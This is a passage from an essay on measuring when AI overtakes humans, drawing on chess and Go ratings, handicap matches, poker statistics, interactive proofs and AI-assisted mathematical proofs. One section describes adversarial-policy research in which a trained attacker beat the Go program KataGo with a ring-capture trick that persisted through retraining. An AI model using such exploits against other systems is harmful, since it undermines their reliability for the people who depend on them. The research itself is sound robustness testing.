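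*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April, called for adding longer tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. But METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Some evaluators may instead have to judge a model by reading transcripts of its work.

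Longer tasks also tend to be less well defined. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, but a month of real work usually involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it assessed their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. So a horizon of one month on METR's tasks would not mean that an agent could replace an employee for a month.

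No particular time horizon marks the point at which AI surpasses people. The scale includes only tasks that somebody has completed or whose completion time somebody can estimate, so people are thought able to do all of them. The Riemann hypothesis has no human completion time, so proving it would not increase a model's horizon.

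## Contests: chess, Go and other games

METR can only measure tasks that people are able to finish, but a contest between a person and a machine has no such limit. In chess, checkmate wins the game, and a spectator who knows only the rules can confirm the result without understanding the reasons for any of the moves. Researchers once used a chess program weaker than the world champions to rank those champions by their moves, but identifying the winner of a match takes no chess skill at all. Games therefore gave people their first clear view of machines overtaking the best humans at something that had seemed to need intelligence.

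However, the rules only determine who won a single game. How well the results show which player is stronger depends on how many games they played and how much luck was involved.

### From results to ratings

Chess players describe strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The formula predicts the score of player A against player B:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

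A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, so the expected score is the average number of points per game. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. If it is 800 points higher, the power of ten is 0.01 and the expected score is 1/1.01, or 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 64 |
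| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |
| 800 | 99 |

The formula also converts scores into rating differences. Someone who scores 76% against an opponent has played about 200 points better. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same. Ratings from two groups that never play each other therefore can't be compared, even if both are called Elo ratings.

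### When machines passed the best chess players

In May 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It was the first machine to win a match against a reigning champion, and many people took this as the moment computers became better than humans at the game.

Deep Blue's six-game match against Kasparov was too short to show that the machine was the stronger player. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Deep Blue's score of 58% corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but with a 95% margin of error, the true difference could have been from about 150 points in Kasparov's favour to about 320 points in Deep Blue's. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4 to 2 the year before.

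The conditions were disputed as well. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones, and the rules let the team change the program between games. Kasparov asked for a rematch, but IBM refused and dismantled the machine.

Results over the next few years were mixed. In 1998, the program Rebel beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5 to 3. Rebel won the four fastest games by 3 to 1 and the two next-fastest by 1.5 to 0.5, but Anand won the two slow games by 1.5 to 0.5. Eight games are too few to prove much, but the results fit the common view that machines passed people at fast chess first. In 2002 and 2003, Kasparov drew two matches against programs, and Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew one.

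The machines then began to win clearly.

| Contest | Machine wins | Draws | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three grandmasters against three programs, 2004 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Michael Adams against Hydra, 2005 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Three former world champions against three programs, 2005 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Vladimir Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 2 |

If the two sides had been equally strong, the machines would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning at least 18 of the 20 decisive games. Their total score of 72% corresponds to a lead of about 166 Elo points. The total combines several programs and several people, so it shows that the leading programs as a group were stronger than these players as a group. Kramnik also had fairer conditions than Kasparov, because he could practise against a copy of the program for weeks before the match.

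One of the two human wins, by Ruslan Ponomariov in November 2005, is the last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. So even with fixed rules and great public interest, good evidence that machines had overtaken people at chess came about eight years after the announcement that they had.

The gap between programs and people then grew. In 2009, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, so its strength came from better software. The best programs now have ratings above 3,600, while the highest official human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If these ratings were on the same scale, the gap of about 720 points would mean an expected score for Carlsen of fewer than two points in 100 games. But programs'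 ratings come almost entirely from games against other programs, so the gap is only a rough guide.

### Giving up a piece

Playing more ordinary games would not measure the gap between a person and a leading program much better. A lead of 800 rating points means an expected score of 99 out of 100, and a lead of 1,200 means 99.9, so it would take hundreds of games to tell them apart. An even match has the same fault as a saturated benchmark, because the score is too close to the maximum to show the size of the gap.

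Chess players have long evened out mismatches by having the stronger side start without one of its pieces. In the nineteenth century, they also used these handicaps, known as odds, as a rating system. An amateur who needed an extra rook against a master was called a "rook player". If a program that gives up a knight scores 50% against a grandmaster, its advantage in skill is worth about a knight.

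For years, chess programs lost to masters when they started the game without one of their knights. Rybka lost all four games at these odds in 2008 to a master well below grandmaster level, and the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5 to 1 at the same odds in 2020. The results since then come mostly from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Blitz games in this table give each player about three minutes, usually with one or two extra seconds per move.

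| Date | Grandmaster | Leela plays without | Speed | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | A knight | Mostly blitz | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | A knight | Mostly blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | A knight | An hour each, plus 30 seconds per move | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | A knight | Blitz | 0.5–8.5 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | 2–14 |
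| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Its queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won easily and Liang lost badly nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change to a network trained for handicap games. Benjamin, a former US champion with a lower rating than either, did better than Liang because an hour gave him enough time to avoid many mistakes. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a description of Leela's draw in the last game as a miracle. A day later, Caruana, the world number two, played nine blitz games and won none.

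Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela on home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura had expected a rook to make more of a difference than it did. Kaufman then tried an even larger handicap, with Leela giving up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games. Grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, came out ahead, despite a losing record on the first day.

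The same results give Leela, playing without its queen, a blitz rating of 2,582 on the International Chess Federation (FIDE) scale, 2,860 on the website Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com. Each rating is relative to a different group of players.

Slow games are the fairest test of what people can do. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Prize money gave the players a reason to try hard, and they played together in a club, which ruled out secret computer help. Leela started 31 games without a rook, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. This 71% score corresponds to a rating lead of 155 points over opponents who averaged 2,166, so Leela performed at about 2,321, roughly the level of a FIDE master. No player beat it with a move accuracy below 97%, as judged by another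 program, and some lost with 92%.

None of Leela's opponents in Jerusalem were grandmasters. Leela performed at 2,909 in blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, also at rook odds. That is almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, and the difference is roughly how much the extra thinking time there helped the human players. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela if given an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 would do so if given an extra knight.

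Most of these reports come from the people who run the program, and some of the online games were casual. But the games are public, so anyone can check the results.

Handicap games are an imperfect measure of chess strength because the results depend partly on how well the program is tuned to play against humans. Kaufman (2025), discussing Benjamin's match, explains that Leela plays worse at odds if it searches too deeply, because it then finds that every move loses against perfect replies and picks the one that delays defeat longest. A shallower search lets it choose moves that a human is likely to answer wrongly. Leela therefore examined only 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move at knight odds, and 800 at queen odds. The developers tuned these settings against programs that imitate grandmasters.

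Winning without a knight therefore takes skill at exploiting human mistakes as well as finding good moves. Both count towards beating people, but Leela may become able to give larger handicaps only because it has got better at setting traps. This seems to be a large part of what happened in 2024.

### Go and the move that looked like a mistake

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. If the two were equally strong, AlphaGo would do at least that well in 6 of the 32 possible sequences of wins and losses, or about 19% of the time. The match was stronger evidence than Deep Blue's, but it didn't prove that AlphaGo was the better player.

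The second game showed the advantage of a test that doesn't need an expert judge. For move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play so early. On the English-language broadcast, one commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won, and professionals came to admire the move. A panel scoring each move during the game might have marked AlphaGo down for one of its best moves.

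A strong player can make a mistake and still win, so a win does not show that every move was good. Commentators can't easily tell whether a machine's strange move is brilliant or bad, and AlphaGo played both kinds. In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo replied with a series of poor moves and lost.

Better evidence came at the turn of the year, when an improved version of AlphaGo, playing online as Master, won all 60 of its games against leading professionals. A player equal to its opponents would do that about once in a billion billion attempts. But a perfect record only sets a minimum for the difference in strength. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 rating points, would still win 60 in a row about one time in 20. The record therefore supports a lead of at least about 500 points, but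 it doesn't show whether the lead was 600 or 2,000.

These were fast games, which favour machines. But in May 2017 AlphaGo also won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, who had three hours per game. The kind of evidence that took about eight years to accumulate in chess took just over a year in Go, partly because AlphaGo improved quickly and partly because a program can play dozens of professionals online in a week.

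In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. This strongly suggests that AlphaGo Zero is also far better than Lee, but the inference assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Elo system makes the same assumption, which is usually, but not always, true in Go.

### How luck hides the better player

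A weaker poker player can easily win for days on good cards alone. Suppose that a player gains d per hand on average and that the results of single hands have a standard deviation of s. The average becomes twice as large as its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) after about

(2 × s / d)² hands.

The same formula works for chess. A player who scores 70% gains 0.2 points per game over an even result, and the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.35, so 12 games are enough to show the advantage. In two-player no-limit hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet everything they have, the standard deviation for a single hand might be 15 big blinds. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. A player who wins 0.15 big blinds per hand, a large advantage among professionals, would need 40,000 hands to show it. A player who wins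 0.05 per hand would need 360,000.

In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. If the standard deviation was 15 big blinds per hand, that loss was about 1.7 standard errors. The organisers called the result a statistical tie, but the professionals thought they had won. In January 2017, the university's next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 3.4 standard errors on the same assumption. The organisers also dealt the same cards twice, with the sides swapped, so that good cards would help the program and the humans about equally.

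Statistical techniques can reduce the number of hands needed to separate skill from luck. In 2019, Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. On the assumption above, luck alone could have moved a result over so few hands by 15 big blinds per 100 hands. The researchers estimated how much of each result came from luck and subtracted it. Pluribus's estimated gain was then 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, which is decent evidence but much weaker than AlphaGo's 60 wins.

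A poker program could therefore be better than every professional for some time before anyone could show it. The same is true of other activities in which luck affects results and people get few attempts. A fund manager or a general may make only a handful of major decisions in a career, so a machine that made better decisions could look worse for years.

### Whether people still add anything

A program that beats every person might still play better with a person's help. Kasparov promoted this idea from 1998 with what became known as advanced chess, in which each player may consult a program. Freestyle tournaments admitted any combination of people and machines.

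The best-known freestyle tournament took place online in 2005. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won. They used three computers and were good at deciding which program to trust in which kind of position. Hydra, the machine that beat Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5.5 to 0.5 that year, took part without human help and did not reach the final stages. People could still improve a machine's play, so humans were not yet obsolete at chess by Genewein and colleagues' criterion, which compares a system working alone with the same system working with people. The amateurs' success also suggests that chess strength was not the main thing people contributed.

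Correspondence chess provides more recent evidence. Players have days to think about each move, and the rules allow them to use programs. *A 30 month tournament* (Fischer, 2016) argues that the continuing success of the same few players proves that they do more than copy a program's moves. Their success does suggest that something distinguishes them, but that could be better computers or more patience in running them. A reader commenting on the article guessed that the programs did 90% of the work.

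Since then, winning has become very rare. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* about how difficult it has become to win at the highest level. Slashdot carried a report that 119 of the 136 games in that championship were draws, and that human error explains some of the other 17. If one group of players had won all 17 against another group, it would still have scored only 56%, equivalent to a lead of about 44 rating points.

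These draws do not quite prove that people no longer help. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well enough, so once programs defend nearly perfectly, no amount of human insight can produce many wins. The Spectator points out that the main championship for chess programs starts games from unbalanced positions because the programs would otherwise draw too often. A fair test of human help could also use such positions, with some entrants using a program alone and others adding a person to the same program on the same hardware. Without such a test, the evidence shows only that any remaining human contribution makes little difference to results in normal chess.

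### How a superhuman program lost

By 2022, the strongest freely available Go program was KataGo, which used methods similar to AlphaGo's and played well above the level of any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker played it repeatedly and learned from the results. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo was searching deeply enough to be superhuman.

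The attacker won by using tricks rather than by playing Go well. Its most effective trick is to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surround the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring at once.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo this way. The attacking program also beat other leading Go programs that it had never trained against, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

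Elo ratings can't represent this result. A score of 97% against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, which would put the attacker even further above any professional. But an early version of the attacker lost easily to human amateurs. The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, as in rock, paper, scissors, so no set of ratings can match all three results.

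KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. The researchers adapted an older attacker until it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, using another form of the ring trick. The developer then added games from this attacker to the training, along with games from an attacker that used a different trick to make KataGo give away two stones. The researchers trained a third attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

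The defence cut the attackers' success rate from 97% to 56%, but the program still lost more than half its games to an opponent that relied on one known trick, so the weakness remained. Newly trained attackers also beat programs that had been through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and programs that used a different type of neural network. This is discouraging because Go should be an easy case, since the rules are simple, nothing is hidden, and the developers knew exactly what kind of attack to expect.

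### Average and worst case

KataGo's record could mean that it was never superhuman, or that "superhuman" usually describes something narrower than people assume. Ratings measure average results against opponents who are trying to play well, and by that measure KataGo is still superhuman despite these experiments. The attackers measured something closer to the worst case, which is its results against whichever opponent is hardest for it.

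People also sometimes fail badly. In 2006, Kramnik overlooked an immediate checkmate that a beginner would have spotted. But the comparison is uneven, because nobody can freeze a professional's mind and play millions of games against it to find its weaknesses. Doing so might well reveal positions that reliably fool grandmasters, and Leela's success when starting without a knight probably comes partly from something similar.

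A professional who lost to the ring trick would work out what had happened and would be unlikely to lose the same way five more times. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so it kept losing the same way until its developer retrained it, and then it lost to variations of the trick. People adapt quickly with very little experience, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. By that standard, KataGo was less intelligent than people, even though it was more skilled at Go than any of them.

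The right standard depends on who the opponents are. A player studying openings can rely on the program's average performance, because the positions in a normal game were not chosen to deceive it. Anyone who uses a machine to detect fraud or guard a network faces people looking for its weak points. For such work, thousands of wins against ordinary opponents are poor evidence that a machine is more dependable than a person, and evaluators would have to pay some people to try to beat it.

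Master's 60 online wins could not have revealed such a flaw, because all of its opponents played more or less as professionals do. Researchers can find mistakes that opponents miss by looking for contradictions in a chess program's judgments of positions.

### What other abilities lack

Chess and Go were unusually good at showing when machines overtook people. Both sides start from nearly the same position, get the same information and pursue the same goal, and the result is final within hours. A program can play hundreds of games, and strong humans are willing to play it, so chance soon has little effect on the overall score. When the machine becomes too strong for an even match, it can play with a handicap, such as starting a chess game without one of its pieces.

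Little intellectual work can be tested the way games can. A physicist developing a theory has no opponent, and nobody can run the same company through the same year 60 times under different managers. People could compare a machine and an expert on many separate projects, but the projects would differ in difficulty, and some would take years to succeed or fail. Testers could also handicap the machine by giving it less time, less data or fewer staff than the people it is compared with, but there is no long record of such contests to show what each disadvantage is worth.

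A chess rating measures only one of the many abilities that general intelligence covers. Even if a machine beat people at most of a thousand different games, someone would still have to decide how much each game should count. Even within Go, KataGo played far better than people in most positions and worse in a few.

Some important activities outside games also have opponents. Companies compete for customers, lawyers argue against each other, and hackers try to get past a network's defences. A break-in either succeeds or fails, so cybersecurity is fairly close to a game in this respect. A lawsuit is less like one, because a judge or jury decides who won and may favour the more persuasive side over the one that is right.

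## Results that can be checked by people who could not produce them

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A person can confirm such an answer without trusting whoever found it, even if the finder is far more capable. For example, anyone with a calculator can see that 89 × 97 is not 8,634, even if a mathematician insists that it is. A skilled lawyer can persuade a jury of something false when the jurors have no such check.

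### Finding and checking

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 8,633. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes fail, and the 24th, 89, works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97.

The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 40-digit number is the product of two 20-digit primes, the same method takes more than 200 million billion divisions, but a person could check the answer by hand in an hour. Mathematicians know much better methods of factoring, but these also become impractical long before multiplication does.

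A correct answer doesn't show whether someone worked it out or already knew it. A person who sets a factoring puzzle by multiplying 89 by 97 already knows the factors of 8,633, and a model might have seen them in its training data. Problems that nobody has solved avoid this difficulty. They also need no answer key, so their setters' knowledge doesn't limit what a system can show.

### Questioning a more capable prover

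Some true claims have no known short proof. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power (the verifier) questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and a dishonest one must have almost no chance of convincing it of a false one.

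The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are the same, or isomorphic, if relabelling the dots of one can produce the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but no relabelling turns one into the other. Anyone can see this with six dots, but the verifier may be unable to tell whether two graphs with thousands of dots are the same.

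To show that two graphs are the same, a prover only has to supply the relabelling. To show that they differ, the prover submits to a test:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover names the graph that it came from.

If the graphs differ, a sufficiently powerful prover is right every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A guessing prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the graphs differ, even though it cannot tell them apart itself. The coin tosses must stay secret, because a prover who saw them could answer correctly without comparing the graphs.

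A fast verifier can use such questioning to check answers to exactly those problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (formally, an amount that grows as a power of the size of the problem), however long it takes. These problems include whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems whose answers can be checked this way and PSPACE is the class that can be solved with that much memory. Adi Shamir proved it, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

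A small example shows how their main technique works. Suppose a verifier wants the sum of f(x, y) = x + 2y + xy over every case where x and y are each 0 or 1. The total is 0 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, but a lying prover claims that it is 8. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, written as an expression in x. The correct expression is 3x + 2, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7, so the liar has to send something else, such as 4x + 2, whose values add up to 8. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 10. The liar's expression gives 42, while f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) is 10 + 22 = 32, which exposes the lie. The two expressions agree only when x is 0, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, this lie has one chance in a million of escaping detection.

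With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values to add up, but the questioning would take only about 100 rounds, one per variable. People could therefore in principle verify conclusions they could never have worked out. Proposals for debate between AI systems before a judge draw on the same theorem. But the theorem applies only to precisely stated problems, and the honest prover may need an enormous amount of computation.

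### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Superior ability can also be recognised less formally, as in chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play them and be as strong as Kasparov. A weaker player can't predict the moves, but can still confidently predict that Kasparov will beat an amateur, because the player knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and how good he is at it.

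Unpredictable moves suggest greater ability only when they reliably lead to good results, since a beginner who moves at random is also hard to predict. But predicting the result requires a track record, and AI had little record on the most famous problems in mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

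### Three results in mathematics

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and its inverse sends (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

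In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* relates. It is a map in three dimensions that has no inverse, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. To check it, someone has to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that do this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives an independent check in the proof assistant Isabelle.

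*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, describes the map as extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A rough count supports the second claim. One of the map's three polynomials has degree 7. A polynomial of degree up to 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

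A result on the unit distance problem takes more work to check. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős found a better grid-based arrangement, in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and conjectured that it was close to the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements that improve on his by a factor of a fixed power of n.

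Mathematicians had to follow a proof, because nobody can check an infinite family of arrangements one at a time. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, verified the proof and wrote a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They observed that it relies crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to earlier human work. Scientific American reports that most experts believed Erdős and had spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than trying to disprove it, which may help explain why people missed the disproof. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, thought AI also had an advantage over people because it could persist in unpromising territory without getting overwhelmed.

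The Riemann hypothesis states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The farther the others can be from this line, the more irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that the distance is at most 3/8. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved that it is zero.

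The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel checks the steps. It needs no mathematical insight, much as a person can multiply two primes without the skill needed to find them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier for anyone faced with such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

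| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent tools compared the statements |
| Could it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several kernels by different programmers accepted it, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof |

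Only the first question needs a number theorist, who has to read a short statement and the definitions it relies on, not 17 million lines. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, a human attempt at the same hypothesis released the same day, provides a contrast. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check of the Lean proof and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and statements on which the results depend. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted this version in a five-hour run.

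### What the human contributed

According to Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the mathematician chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished Alpöge. One was to link a particular construction into a chain whose length grows as the square root of the quantity being studied, which Alpöge expected would shock other mathematicians. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the whole proof to AlphaGo's move 37.

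Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone, and that if AGI had arrived, no mathematician would have had to guide the process. Some evidence supports the first claim. Anthropic had asked Claude to try the hypothesis earlier in the year, and Claude failed, although it found a new partial result. But that attempt came before some of the ideas that Alpöge built on. To measure the human contribution, someone would have to give the same model the same starting ideas, first without Alpöge and then with other mathematicians, and nobody has done this.

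Other results needed much less guidance. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are good evidence that models can solve open problems largely by themselves, but a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. The 377 results would represent a success rate of about 75% if the models tried 500 problems, but less than 1% if they tried 50,000.

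An AI can also succeed because a problem happens to suit machines. Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That is a good reason to give it more weight than a problem someone picked after seeing the solution. But the proof doesn't show that the AI is better than mathematicians at choosing questions or teaching students, let alone that it is better at running a hospital.

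### Whether solving problems is the point

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, released a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. They fear that companies will break this process by mass-producing solutions.

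The argument resembles the objection to giving machines IQ tests. In people, solving a hard problem goes with understanding it, but that may not be true of machines. The Riemann proof seems to fit this concern. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's human-readable guide, which three AI systems helped to write, had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not fully prove.

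In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. He thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to tell anyone at either end that their temperament is wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper replies from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Nguyen argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Doğan agrees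 that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. Doğan writes that it would be strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists and argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand. By that definition, Claude and Alpöge have not proved the Riemann hypothesis. But they have established that it is true, which is enough to compare their ability to settle the question with everyone else's.

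People's understanding of a result can also change. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had managed to understand an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement. A machine might also become better than people at explaining mathematics. Researchers could test this by having the machine teach a new proof to one group of students and a mathematician teach the same proof to another. This test would take longer than checking a proof with a kernel, and its result would be less certain.

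### Checking by waiting

Forecasts about the world are also hard to make and easy to check, once the event has happened or failed to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that rain really has an 80% chance on each of many days.

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average over many days |
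|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Honest forecasts get the best average score, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. A single forecast proves little about a forecaster's skill. Mowshowitz reports that Claude gave such an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days. That forecast earns almost the worst possible score, but on average one in 2,000 events that a perfect forecaster rates at 0.05% will still happen.

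ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI explains that some of its questions come from prediction markets and that a program generates the rest from databases of things such as share prices. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

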